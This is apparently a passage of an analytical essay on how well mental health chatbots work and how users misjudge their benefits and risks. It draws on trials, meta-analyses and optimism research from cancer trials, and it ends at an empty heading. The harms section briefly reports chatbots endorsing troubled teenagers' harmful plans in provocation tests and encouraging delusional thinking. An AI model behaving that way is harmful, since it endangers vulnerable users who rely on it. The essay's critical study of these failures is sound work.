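Once the waiting-list figures are subtracted, the chatbot did worst on post-traumatic stress, although its result there was the best in the Kai column. The 4-point difference is well within what chance would produce, since only 36 Kai users and 46 people on the waiting list started above the cutoff for post-traumatic stress.

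The benefit attributable to a chatbot can be larger than the improvement a user notices, as well as smaller. On an anxiety scale from 0 to 21, Kai users' average score fell from 7.22 to 6.31, while the waiting-list group's rose from 7.50 to 8.66. More than half of the difference between these changes came from the waiting-list group getting worse. A student whose anxiety stayed level through the term might conclude that Kai had done nothing for her, although she would probably have been more anxious without it.

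Kai is also better supervised than most wellness chatbots. Software flags messages that suggest acute distress, and licensed clinicians review them. Three months later, the advantage on depression had shrunk to 50.9% against 37.3% and was no longer statistically significant. By then, more than a third of the students had stopped answering the questionnaires.

### What an effect of 0.3 means

Researchers often report a standardised effect rather than the number of people who improved. This is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pooled 14 randomised trials with 6,314 participants and found an average effect of 0.30 on symptoms such as depression and anxiety, but few users could say whether that is a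 large effect.

An effect of 0.3 means that a randomly chosen chatbot user would have a better score than a randomly chosen person from the control group about 58% of the time. If the chatbot did nothing, the figure would be 50%.

The calculation assumes that scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, and that the two people are chosen independently. The gap between their scores then averages 0.3 of a group's standard deviation, and the gap's own standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41, times the group's. Dividing 0.3 by 1.41 gives 0.21, so the average gap is 0.21 of its own standard deviations above zero, and the chance that any one gap is above zero is 58%. This figure is only approximate when scores bunch at one end, as they do when most people have few symptoms.

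A useless chatbot would score 50% on this measure, so a score of 58% doesn't mean that the chatbot helps 58% of people. The attributable benefit from the same effect depends on how many people would have improved anyway. If that number is 30 in 100, and "improved" means passing a fixed point on the scale, then moving everybody up by 0.3 standard deviations raises it to 41, an attributable benefit of 11 in 100. The invented app above, with its figures of 40 and 30, therefore has an effect of roughly 0.3.

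### Trials against a waiting list

Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, tested Flourish, an app close to a typical wellness chatbot. Its chatbot, Sunnie, asks about the user's mood, talks it over and suggests activities such as writing in a journal or complimenting someone. In autumn 2024 the researchers randomly assigned 486 undergraduates at three US colleges either to a waiting list or to the app, with instructions to use it at least twice a week.

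After six weeks, students with the app reported more positive feelings than those on the waiting list, with an effect size of 0.33. By the conversion above, a random user would score higher than a random student on the waiting list about 59% of the time. Users also gained in resilience and belonging, and their loneliness fell faster. Their mindfulness scores held steady while the waiting list's declined. The app had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety, stress or negative feelings in general.

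Stuart, who wants his mood to lift, could take some encouragement from this, but somebody who wanted to be less anxious could not. Most of the positive results were only just statistically significant, however. Two of the researchers also work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third advises it and holds shares. Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that because they compared the app with a waiting list, they cannot separate the effect of its content from the effect of simply taking part and feeling supported.

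The Therabot trial's participants were more seriously ill. It enrolled 210 adults who had depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers gave 106 of them the chatbot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list. According to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026), users' symptoms fell by an average of 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for eating concerns.

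The 51% is the average fall in users' symptoms, not the share of users Therabot helped. It compares users only with themselves before and after, like the 40 in the invented example, and the announcement gives no matching figure for the waiting list. Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau report in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* that users improved significantly more than controls at both four and eight weeks, so the chatbot caused some of the fall. But if people on the waiting list improved at all, it caused less than the full 51%.

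Users of other chatbots also can't assume that the Therabot result applies to them. Therabot's developers trained it on dialogues written to reflect good therapeutic practice, and staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and corrected 13 inappropriate replies. Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) point out in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health* that Therabot's researchers also screened out people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis, and that clinicians read every message the chatbot sent. The Therabot team themselves described existing companion chatbots as engaging but "not trained or evaluated for treating clinical-level mental health symptoms", as quoted in Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025).

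### When the control group also talks to a chatbot

Comparing an app with a waiting list is a weak test of the app, because participants know whether they were given it, and expecting to improve may itself cause some improvement. A stricter test gives the control group something to do as well.

The largest such trial, *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. It recruited 2,302 people representative of the UK population. Most talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while the control group talked to it about their hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants answered questions about their well-being and whether they had followed any advice.

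About 75% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. The figure was still 62% among people with the most severe problems, so they were not just accepting trivial suggestions. But immediately after the conversation, those who had discussed a problem had slightly lower well-being than those who had talked about hobbies, perhaps because thinking about a problem is less pleasant than thinking about a hobby. At the follow-up, the two groups did not differ in well-being.

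The paper's full title adds that the advice "does not improve their well-being". The trial found that discussing a personal problem with GPT-4o was no better for people than chatting to it about something they enjoy. It cannot show that chatbots do nothing, because everyone in it talked to one. Luettgau and colleagues report that well-being in both groups had drifted back to roughly where it started, which counts against a lasting benefit from either conversation. But without a group that had no conversation, there is no way to know what well-being would have been otherwise, and the trial tested only one 20-minute session.

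People who had followed the chatbot's advice rated its help about one point higher, on a five-point scale, than people who had not, and their well-being had improved more. The same was true in the control group, where the advice concerned hobbies. Perhaps acting on almost any suggestion does people good, or perhaps people who were already ready to make changes were more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. Either way, a user who feels better after taking the advice has a natural reason to credit what the chatbot told her about her problem, and the trial suggests that she would often be wrong.

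A much smaller trial includes the group that the British one lacks. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) divided 147 English-speaking adults among a purpose-built therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT and no chatbot. Each person in the first two groups was supposed to have nine conversations over three weeks. On one standard depression questionnaire, both groups did better than the people without a chatbot, with effects of 0.47 for the therapy chatbot and 0.44 for ChatGPT. On a second depression questionnaire, and on measures of anxiety and well-being, the differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

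So talking to a chatbot may be better than nothing for low mood, but a therapy chatbot may not help much more than a general one. The evidence for the second claim is thin, because only 39% of the therapy chatbot's users finished all their sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group, and a trial of this size could easily miss a real difference. *GenAI-DBT* (2026) describes an even smaller comparison, in which 45 students practised mindfulness with a specialised chatbot, a general one or a web page. The formats differed more in how much students used them than in how students said they felt afterwards.

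### The newest meta-analyses

Several meta-analyses, which pool the results of many trials, were published in 2026. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) covers 29 trials in adults who already had symptoms of depression or anxiety. More than half of the chatbots in those trials followed pre-written rules, whereas *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* covers only chatbots that use AI. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* covers university students, and *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* covers only depression. In the table, a positive effect means fewer symptoms, and the last column applies the conversion explained above.

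| Meta-analysis | Outcome | Trials | Effect | Chance that a random user does better than a random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Symptoms of several kinds | 14 | 0.30 | 58% |
| Gong and colleagues | Depression | 27 | 0.55 | 65% |
| Gong and colleagues | Anxiety | 25 | 0.26 | 57% |
| *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* | Depression | 10 | 0.40 | 61% |
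| *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* | Anxiety | 8 | 0.03 | 51% |
| *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents* | Depression | 3 | 0.41 | 61% |
| *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents* | Anxiety | 4 | 0.44 | 62% |
| *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots* | Depression | 11 | 0.46 | 63% |

The average effects for depression are fairly close together, although the interval around the last one, from -0.10 to 1.02, includes zero. The reviews probably share many trials, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. For anxiety, their estimates range from no effect to one as large as that for depression. Anxious and depressed users who expect the same help from a chatbot may therefore be wrong by different amounts.

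Much less of this evidence concerns well-being, which is what wellness chatbots are promoted as improving. Zhang and colleagues deliberately left out positive outcomes such as happiness. *The effectiveness of CBT-based NLP-enabled AI conversational agents for mental health intervention*, which covers 15 trials, includes positive feelings but reports no significant effect on them after correcting for unpublished results. Flourish, whose suggestions are not mainly CBT exercises, did improve positive feelings, but one trial by a company's own staff is weak evidence against a pooled result.

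The benefits also seem to fade. Gong and colleagues found that the effect on depression fell to 0.32 at follow-up, and the effect on anxiety was no longer distinguishable from zero. They rated the certainty of their evidence as low or very low. A common problem was that participants who knew whether they had the chatbot scored their own symptoms.

An average over such different trials is also an unreliable guide to any one app. Zhang and colleagues' 14 trials include one in which ChatGPT answered older patients' questions before knee surgery and another in which students on an English course practised speaking with a chatbot. Because the results varied so much, they calculated a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new setting would probably fall. It runs from -0.85 to 1.67. If 30 in 100 people would improve anyway, using a chatbot could lead to anything from about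 22 fewer people improving to about 57 more.

This limits what anyone can call a misestimation, because the best available frequency is sometimes so vague that only extreme estimates are clearly wrong. We can say Stuart is wrong by 50 points because his invented notice gives the results of a good study of his own app. A user of an untested app who also expected it to help 60 people in 100 would be just outside the range, and one who expected 50 would be inside it. Both are probably too hopeful, since most of the evidence suggests much smaller benefits.

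### What users expect and what they report

To measure misestimation, researchers need users' estimates, but most surveys instead ask people who have already used a chatbot whether it helped.

Moore and colleagues describe a survey by Rousmaniere and colleagues of US adults who had a mental health condition and used language models. Almost half had used one for mental health support, and more than half of those found it helpful, while 9% had received dismissive, wrong or offensive replies. Grohol (2026), in *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner*, reports that 48.7% of people with mental health concerns had sought such support, a figure that appears to come from the same survey. If so, it covers only people who already used language models, and the share among everyone with mental health concerns would be lower.

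Participants in trials are even more enthusiastic. In two trials that Gong and colleagues reviewed, 86% and 83% of participants were satisfied with their chatbot. In the Flourish trial, researchers asked participants an open question about their experience with the app, and 58% of the answers mentioned better overall well-being.

That 58% is the share of app users who said they felt better, and is unrelated to the 58% chance calculated earlier. There is no comparison figure for it, because students on the waiting list could not say what using the app was like. Suppose that 30% of students would have felt clearly better by the end of term without the app. An effect of 0.33 would then raise the share to about 42%, so about 12 in 100 would feel better because of the app. A new user who read "58% reported better well-being" and took it as her chance of being helped would overestimate that chance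 by 46 percentage points, even though nobody had told her anything false.

Kai's trial has the clearest example of a gap between perceived helpfulness and measured benefit, in students who had group therapy with human therapists. Of these students, 91.1% called the sessions helpful, yet their anxiety rose over the 12 weeks by almost exactly as much as it did among students on the waiting list. Their ratings were a very poor guide to relief from anxiety, but the students were not necessarily mistaken. The therapy did reduce depression compared with waiting, and students also said they valued being with others who had similar troubles, so they may have been rating one of those things.

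Mahat-Shamir, Payes and Kagan, in *Perceived Support Is Not Psychological Change*, distinguish three things people can mean by "it helped": feeling heard, having fewer symptoms for a while, and changing in some lasting way. They doubt that chatbots alone achieve the third, but their argument rests more on psychoanalytic theory than on trials. The distinction is useful even without that argument. A woman who says that her chatbot helps her every evening may be right if she means that she feels heard, but she would be overestimating its help if she meant that she was recovering from depression.

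Users can also expect too little. Grohol cites experiments by De Freitas and colleagues in which AI companions reduced loneliness, a result that held across several studies. The researchers also concluded that people underestimate how much relief a companion will give them. Such underestimation is plausible in users who assume that a program cannot comfort a person, and it would be a negative misestimation of the short-term effect on loneliness. It is unclear whether these users are also too pessimistic about the long run because, as Grohol notes, the long-term effects of companions are poorly understood.

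None of the trials described above reports asking participants how much they expected to benefit and then comparing each person's forecast with their result. The trials report frequencies, and the surveys report opinions that different people formed after using different products, so subtracting one from the other would not measure misestimation. This evidence can't show how large the typical user's error is, or even whether it is an overestimate.

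A trial could compare users' expectations with the chatbot's actual effect at little extra cost. Before assigning participants to groups, researchers would ask each of them how many out of 100 people like them would feel clearly better after two months because of the chatbot, and how many would feel better without it. Researchers could then compare the average answers with the results of the two groups. They would still not know whether the chatbot had helped any particular participant, since nobody can observe how that person would have done without it.

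### Estimating the harms

Stuart estimates the risk of feeling worse at zero and the risk stated in his notice is 3 in 100, so his misestimation is -3 percentage points. This is much smaller than his 50-point misestimation of benefit, but it could matter more to someone for whom feeling worse would be dangerous.

Estimates of harm need the same three specifications as estimates of benefit. In the UK trial, between 6% and 8% of participants in each group had moved into the clinical range for depression or anxiety by the follow-up. The rates were about the same whether people had received advice or talked about their hobbies, so the trial gives no sign that the advice was to blame. A newspaper could still truthfully report that some people became depressed after taking advice from a chatbot. As with the benefits, the trial cannot show how many would have got worse without any chatbot.

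Luettgau and colleagues filtered GPT-4o's output and later reviewed the replies the filter had caught. They judged that 0.09% of all replies were potentially harmful, but without the filter, almost 1% of participants (22 of 2,302) would have received at least one such reply.

Each participant had only one conversation. If every conversation carried the same independent risk, a person who had 100 conversations without a filter would have about a 62% chance of receiving at least one potentially harmful reply. This assumption is crude, since risk surely depends on who is talking and about what, but it shows how a risk that sounds negligible in one conversation can become substantial for a regular user. Most such replies would presumably do no damage, because people can ignore bad advice, although most participants in this trial followed the advice they were given.

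Chatbots give harmful responses far more often in tests designed to provoke them. For *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, Clark (2025) posed as three troubled teenagers and pressed ten chatbots to endorse six bad ideas, such as dropping out of school or dating a teacher. By Clark's count, the chatbots endorsed 19 of the 60 proposals, or 32%, though the breakdown by proposal adds up to 20. Nine of the ten supported a depressed girl's plan to stay in her room for a month and talk only to her AI friends. None supported trying cocaine. ChatGPT and Gemini each endorsed one idea, while the companion chatbot Nomi endorsed five.

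The 0.09% and 32% figures differ mostly because they count different things. The 0.09% is a share of all replies to ordinary adults with ordinary problems, while the 32% is a share of deliberately difficult requests from fictional teenagers in serious trouble. A typical user who took 32% as her own risk would greatly overestimate it, and a suicidal 15-year-old who relied on 0.09% might underestimate hers just as badly.

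Both figures are also old. Clark's tests date from 2025, as do those in which Moore and colleagues found that language models sometimes encouraged delusional thinking. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o. Moore and colleagues found that larger and newer models still made such errors, but that comparison ended in April 2025. Models released since then may do better or worse, so none of these rates can be taken as the failure rate of a chatbot that someone downloads in December 2026.

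Short tests may miss the most serious harms. Morrin (2026) argues in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that some users deteriorate gradually over days or weeks of conversation, even when no single reply looks unsafe. They may sleep less, see fewer people and become more certain of a strange belief. Most safety tests consist of one or a few exchanges. When OpenAI ran a 40-turn test about suicide and self-harm in 2025, the August version of its GPT-5 model gave fewer desirable responses as conversations grew longer, while the October version was more consistent.

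Several people have died after months of conversation with chatbots, and Morrin describes some of these cases. They are good evidence that something can go terribly wrong, but they do not show how often it does, because nobody has counted how many people had similar conversations, or how many of those who died would have died anyway. Morrin proposes that clinicians report suspected cases systematically and that patients be able to donate their transcripts, linked to their health records, so that researchers can calculate rates. Until then, there is no good figure for correcting users' estimates of the risk of such a crisis, whether they think it is one in a thousand or one in a million.

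Mahat-Shamir and colleagues warn that the comfort of a chatbot may also lead people to put off seeking care, but they do not estimate how often this happens or how much harm it does. The trials do not provide an estimate either. They compared chatbots with waiting lists, group therapy or other chatbots over a few weeks or months, and both Shoshani and colleagues and Kuta and colleagues excluded people who were already in treatment.

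How much someone loses by trying an app first depends on what care was available. Grohol cites a US study in which only 18.5% of psychiatrists could see new patients, with a median wait of 67 days for an in-person appointment. A woman who tries an app for eight weeks before she calls would wait 123 days in all instead of 67, but she would lose no time if she joined the queue on the day she downloaded the app.

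## When is hoping for a good result a mistake?

Tess knows that her app makes 10 in 100 users feel better, and she hopes to be one of them. Her hope can't be false, because she isn't predicting anything. But suppose she starts to think she is more likely than other users to be among the ten, because things tend to work out for her. She still knows what the app is for and can still give the right figure for users in general, but she now also has a belief about how she compares with them, which can be wrong.

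### Two kinds of optimism

Horng and Grady treated hope as always tolerable. Lynn Jansen, an ethicist at Oregon Health & Science University, argued in *Two concepts of therapeutic optimism* (2011) that "therapeutic optimism" covers two phenomena, one ethically benign and the other potentially worrying. In Jansen's view, writers often talk past one another because they do not separate the two.

Dispositional optimism, a general tendency to expect good things, is the benign kind of optimism. Someone with this trait is as hopeful about her job as about her treatment. According to The Hastings Center's *Unrealistic Optimism Appears Common in Early Cancer Trials* (2011), this outlook is neither realistic nor unrealistic. It involves no prediction about a particular event that the facts could contradict.

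Unrealistic optimism is the unfounded belief that one will do better than similar people in a particular situation. Being cheerful or gloomy in general does not determine whether someone has this bias about a particular clinical trial.

Some hopes are neither misconceptions nor misestimates. Hallowell and colleagues explain that Jansen distinguishes optimism as a general trait from "situational" optimism, which is hope about a particular event and may be realistic or unrealistic. Thomas knows his odds and hopes to be "one of the 5%", so he is realistic about his trial, though he may be pessimistic about everything else.

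Jansen also thought that unrealistic situational optimism leaves people open to manipulation, because outside influences can feed it. Hallowell and colleagues interviewed 27 obstetricians and midwives working on a trial of a drug for retained placenta, and saw how readily such optimism changes. The staff did not know which women had received the drug and which a placebo, but their optimism rose and fell with the deliveries they watched and their guesses about who had received which. Hallowell and colleagues accept Jansen's distinction but object that it does not explain how the different kinds of optimism show themselves, interact or affect what people do.

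### How researchers measure the bias

In *Unrealistic Optimism in Early-Phase Oncology Trials*, Jansen, Appelbaum and colleagues (2011) looked for the bias by asking cancer patients to rate their chances of five outcomes compared with others in the same trial. The outcomes, listed in the ASCO Post's *‘Unrealistic Optimism’ Poses Ethical Challenges, May Affect Informed Consent Process*, were being cured by existing drugs, being cured by the trial drugs, having their cancer controlled by the trial drugs, getting some health benefit from the trial, and having a health problem because of the drugs.

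Nobody knows how well a drug works in an early trial, so researchers cannot check a patient's estimate against the true rate, but they can check whether patients' estimates are consistent with one another. If everyone judged accurately, patients who rated their chances above average would balance those who rated theirs below, and the typical answer would be "average". If the typical answer is clearly more favourable, the group as a whole is too optimistic.

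This method can show that a group is biased, but not which members are. If all ten runners in a race expect to finish in the top five, five of them are wrong, but before the race nobody can say which five. Similarly, a patient who rates her chances above average may be right, because she may be younger and fitter than the others. Crites and Kodish (2012), in *Unrealistic Optimism and the Ethics of Phase I Cancer Research*, therefore call such a belief unrealistic only when the person has no good reason for it.

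Jansen and colleagues make an exception for early-phase trials. Jansen told The ASCO Post that patients in these trials should not think there is anything special about themselves, so they ought to answer "I'm average". If that is right, any answer better than average is a sign of bias in the patient who gives it. This is a strong assumption, because patients differ in age, fitness and earlier treatment, and they know some of this about themselves.

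Comparing oneself too favourably with others is also a different error from overestimating one's own chances. In *Taking Stock of Unrealistic Optimism*, Shepperd, Klein and colleagues (2013) call the first error comparative and the second absolute, and divide each by whether researchers measure it in individuals or in groups, which gives four types of unrealistic optimism. Stuart, who expects a 60% chance of benefit when the true figure is 10%, makes an absolute error, which is a misestimation. If he thinks the app helps 60% of users, he makes no comparative error. Another user might think the app helps 2% of users but give herself a 10% chance. Her estimate for herself is correct, but she makes a comparative error because she has no reason to think her chances are better than other people's.

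Shepperd and colleagues note that critics have mainly attacked research on comparative optimism in groups, which is what the cancer studies measured. These critics argue that accurate answers can look optimistic. Suppose that 3 in 100 users of an app will feel worse, and that every user knows whether she will be one of them. Each user rates her risk against the average, on a scale from -3 (much lower) to +3 (much higher). The 97 who will be fine answer -1, since their risk of zero is only a little below the average of 3%. The other three answer +3. The average answer is (3 × 3 − 97) / 100, or -0.88, so the group appears to underestimate its risk although nobody has made a mistake. To balance the others, each of the three would have to answer about +32, but the scale stops at +3.

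*Unrealistic comparative optimism* (Harris, de Molière and colleagues, 2017) describes five studies that controlled for such statistical effects and found no remaining optimism. In two of them, people even overestimated the chance of severe outcomes relative to neutral ones.

For a rare benefit, however, the same effect makes people look too pessimistic. If 10 in 100 users will benefit and everybody knows who they are, the average answer is (10 × 3 − 90) / 100, or −0.60. Tumours responded in only about one in ten patients in phase I trials of that period, so the effect should have made the patients look pessimistic about benefiting, but they looked hopeful. Some may have counted other things besides a shrinking tumour as benefits, but the criticism still weakens these results less than it would weaken a survey about a rare harm, such as becoming dependent on a chatbot.

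### The two cancer-trial studies

The 72 patients in the 2011 study had joined early-phase trials in New York. OncLive's *Excessive Optimism Plagues Early Cancer Studies* (2011) reports that 59.7% were unrealistically optimistic about the trial drug controlling their cancer, 62.5% about getting a health benefit from it, and 38.9% about avoiding a health problem. The group showed no significant bias on the two questions about a cure. The 38.9% is not a majority, although The ASCO Post describes all three biases as majority views. A group can still be too optimistic on average when only a minority of its patients are, if most of the others answer "average".

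According to the Hastings Center, 72% of the patients understood that their trial aimed to produce knowledge for future patients and not necessarily to benefit them. Patients who misunderstood this were not significantly more biased than the rest. The sample was narrow, since all the patients came from one institution and all but two had blood cancer or a related bone marrow disorder. Jansen and colleagues also had no data on people who had turned down a trial, so they could not tell whether optimists are more likely to join.

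Jansen and several of the same colleagues repeated the work on a larger scale in *The Impact of Unrealistic Optimism on Informed Consent in Early-Phase Oncology Trials* (2016). They interviewed 171 patients at two US sites and found significant bias on eight of nine questions. Patients with a stronger bias were worse at appreciating their own role in the study and its risks and benefits for them. But the researchers found no significant link between the bias and patients' understanding of the trial's purpose (p = 0.54) or their sense that they could decline (p = 0.91).

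Jansen and colleagues also compared what patients understood with what they appreciated:

| Answer about the trial's purpose | Patients | Appreciated their role in the study | Appreciated their treatment in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understood it | 101 | 41 (41%) | 20 (20%) |
| Gave a mixed answer | 20 | 2 (10%) | 3 (15%) |
| Did not understand it | 50 | 8 (16%) | 13 (26%) |

Patients who understood the trial's purpose were more likely to appreciate their role in it, but most of them still did not. Understanding the purpose made no significant difference to whether they appreciated their treatment. Like the 25-year-old woman in the 1982 interviews, many of these patients could state a fact about the trial without seeing what it meant for them.

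### Is the bias a separate error?

Neither study found that patients who mistook the trial for treatment were the most optimistic, though they should have been if that mistake had made patients too optimistic. Education made no clear difference either. On a bias score where zero would mean no bias, patients with a high school education or less averaged 0.94, those who had been to college 1.06 and those with graduate or professional training 0.97.

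These results suggest that a patient with the bias understands the facts about the trial but then misjudges what they mean for her. That would explain why the bias was associated with poor appreciation but not with poor understanding.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. A p-value of 0.54 means that if there were no link, just over half of such samples would still show one at least this strong. It doesn't prove that there is no link, and 171 patients are too few to rule out a weak one. The association with appreciation also exists partly because both sets of questions measure much the same belief. A patient who expects to do better than everyone else in her trial will probably do badly on questions about whether she appreciates its risks and benefits.

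But in what appear to be the same 171 patients, *Dispositional optimism and therapeutic expectations in early-phase oncology trials* (Jansen, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2016) found that those with more unrealistic optimism did show more therapeutic misconception on a questionnaire designed to measure it (p = 0.0001). The two papers may be compatible. A questionnaire on therapeutic misconception can include questions about whether patients think the research team will tailor their own care, which is closer to appreciation than to knowing the trial's purpose. If this questionnaire included such questions, unrealistic optimism is separate from misunderstanding what a trial is for, but overlaps with the original idea of therapeutic misconception, which included failures of appreciation.

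The same paper supports Jansen's claim that the two kinds of optimism are different. The correlation between dispositional and unrealistic optimism was only 0.215, so each accounts for less than 5% of the variation in the other. Dispositional optimists expected more benefit from the trial than other patients did, but they were no more likely to have a therapeutic misconception. We therefore can't tell from a patient's high expectation whether they are biased about the trial or hopeful about life in general.

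### Does the bias matter if the choice would be the same?

In The ASCO Post, Jimmie Holland, a psychiatrist who worked with cancer patients, objected to calling some optimism "unrealistic". Holland said the label makes an ordinary reaction to terrible odds sound abnormal, and doubted that people live well without some hope.

Other defenders make the narrower claim that unrealistic optimism need not harm a person's autonomy unless it leads to choices that clearly conflict with her values and goals. *Balancing ethical norms and duties for the introduction of new medicines* (Maksimova, van Thiel and colleagues, 2024) describes this view. Suppose a patient wants to try everything, whatever the odds. She thinks her chance of benefiting from a trial is 30%, but she would join just as gladly if it were 5%. Joining fits her values even though her optimism is mistaken.

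Defenders of this view compare unrealistic optimism to waiving information. Patients may tell a doctor that they do not want to hear the odds, so perhaps they may also do without realistic beliefs. *Does unrealistic optimism undermine patient autonomy?* (2023) rejects the comparison, partly because a patient who declines information knows that she lacks it, whereas an unrealistic optimist does not know that she has given anything up. It also argues that unrealistic optimism can threaten autonomy even when it would not change the patient's decision.

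Maksimova and colleagues give a reason to take the second reply seriously: unrealistic optimism also affects decisions outside the treatment. The patient who would join the trial even at a 5% chance might put off visiting her sister until she is better, because she believes the chance is 30%. Postponing the visit may go against her values even though joining the trial fits them. In *Informed consent for early-phase clinical trials*, Halpern, Paolo and Huang suggest asking patients what they are giving up by taking part, which could reveal such plans.

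The same question is useful for chatbot users. An app may cost little, and someone who overestimates her chances of benefiting might have tried it anyway. But if she gives up her place on a waiting list for therapy because she is so sure the app will work for her, her optimism has affected a more important decision than whether to download it.

### "It will work for me"

Cancer patients may be unrealistically optimistic because they think they can influence the result. *Perceptions of control and unrealistic optimism* (2018) reports that 171 patients in early-phase trials believed they had at least some control over all nine outcomes the researchers asked about. This sense of control was the only factor tested that independently predicted unrealistic optimism. A patient can take her tablets on time and eat well, but she has little control over whether a new drug shrinks her tumour.

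A chatbot user has more influence over her results. She can choose whether to finish the exercises and how candid to be. Many people do not finish, as in Kuta and colleagues' trial, so if completing the sessions makes a difference, a user who has finished every course she ever started has some reason to expect a better result than average. The same belief would be unrealistic in a user who has abandoned four similar apps.

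Purohit and Heuer warned, however, that users who steer the conversation can feel in control when they are not. Bortolotti (2018), in *Optimism, Agency, and Success*, lists the illusion of control alongside the optimism bias and the belief that one is better than average. A chatbot that lets its user choose the subject, pace and tone could encourage all three beliefs.

The closest survey evidence concerns ChatGPT in general. In *I see a double-edged sword*, Chung, Kim and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,004 people in the US, who tended to think they would benefit from ChatGPT more than others would and rated themselves better than others at using it critically, ethically and efficiently. The size of this perceived advantage in skill depended on how much people thought they knew about ChatGPT, not on how much they actually knew. Actual knowledge should have made a difference if their belief in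 their superior skill was well founded.

The survey did not ask about emotional support, and it compared respondents with people in general. A programmer may be right that she benefits more from ChatGPT than most people. But she would need a different reason to think it will relieve loneliness better for her than for other lonely people.

### "Others might become dependent, but I would not"

Communication researchers have long studied a similar belief about the mass media. *The first-person effect. A reconsideration of two meta-analyses* recounts how Davison named the "third-person effect", the tendency to overestimate how much the media influence other people. Someone who believes that advertising works on her neighbours but that she sees through it may think the same way about a chatbot that keeps asking follow-up questions.

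Little research has examined this belief among chatbot users. The studies of wellness chatbots covered so far did not ask users to compare their own risk of dependence with that of similar users. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* counts nine articles that mention bonding and emotional dependence as a risk, but mentioning a risk does not show whether users think it applies to them.

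In the experiment reported in *Alter egos alter engagement*, some participants talked to a well-being chatbot from another person's perspective, while a control group spoke for themselves. Those who took another perspective were more sceptical and saw more risk, with an average score of 3.09 against 2.31, but the two groups were about equally confident that the chatbot would be effective. This is indirect evidence that imagining someone else using a chatbot may make its dangers easier to see. However, no participant rated both their own risk and another person's, and speaking as someone else may have made people wary just because it felt strange.

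Most people who say they would not become dependent on a chatbot are probably right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites OpenAI's finding that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. By this measure, a random user who predicts that she will not show these signs next week has a 99.85% chance of being right.

The 0.15% figure covers everyone who uses ChatGPT, including people who only want help with spreadsheets. If one in 20 users (an invented number) came for emotional support, and all the attached users were in that group, the rate there would be 3%. The risk over several years could also be higher than the risk in a single week. A lonely user who knows only the 0.15% figure could underestimate her own risk many times over, even if she doesn't think she is stronger than other lonely users.

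Whether a user is wrong to hope she won't become dependent also depends on what counts as dependence. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, compares participants it classes as dependent on AI with the rest. Both groups' median answers were the lowest possible on whether chatbots had damaged their relationships and whether they felt an unbearable emptiness when a chatbot became distant. Perhaps these young adults' reliance on AI did them little harm, or perhaps they did not notice the harm. A user who says "I would not become dependent" may mean that she would not feel such emptiness, while her friends would judge her dependence by the hours she spends with the chatbot.

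A user who tells her chatbot not to flatter her and keeps to a time limit can reasonably claim to be more careful than most, so she has some reason to think she is at lower risk. But knowing about a risk is weak evidence of being immune to it. Vecchione and colleagues' participants recognised the commercial tricks, and several still found it hard to stop.

### When expectation changes the result

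Expecting an app to help may itself make users feel better, or at least make them say that they do. In an experiment published in 2023, Pataranutaporn and colleagues told each of 310 people that a mental health chatbot was caring, that it was manipulative, or that it had no motives. The chatbot worked the same way in all three groups, but those told that it was caring rated it as more trustworthy, empathetic and effective. After the conversation, 88% of them believed the description they had been given, compared with 44% of those told that the chatbot was manipulative.

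Half of the participants talked to a program built on GPT-3, which OpenAI has long since replaced, and half to a much simpler program. The effect was stronger with GPT-3. Today's chatbots are far more fluent, which could make it easier for users to see them as caring, but also gives users more evidence of their own for judging them.

Later experiments have varied who people think is helping them. *Bridging the Human–AI Trust Gap* examines why people judge the effectiveness of counselling differently when it comes from a language model rather than a human expert. One experiment in the paper randomly assigned 200 people to one of the two providers and tested whether perceived risk and perceived competence explained the difference. Koko's co-founder similarly reported that help lost its appeal once people knew a machine was involved, though his evidence came from an uncontrolled test.

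All this evidence concerns how people rate a chatbot or its messages. A user can rate an app as effective because she expected it to be, even if she sleeps no better. The trials that measured symptoms don't show whether expectation improves them either. In Kuta and colleagues' trial, ChatGPT and the therapy chatbot did about equally well on one depression questionnaire. Expectation could explain that result, but so could both chatbots being helpful.

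An experiment could separate these explanations by giving everyone the same app and varying only the introduction. Half of the participants would hear an enthusiastic account and half a neutral one, and the researchers would record each person's expectations before they started. Besides questionnaires, the researchers would need a measure that depends less on opinion, such as sleep recorded by a device. If the enthusiastic group rated the app higher but did not sleep longer, expectation would have raised their opinion of the app without improving their sleep.

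### Can a hope that fulfils itself be an error?

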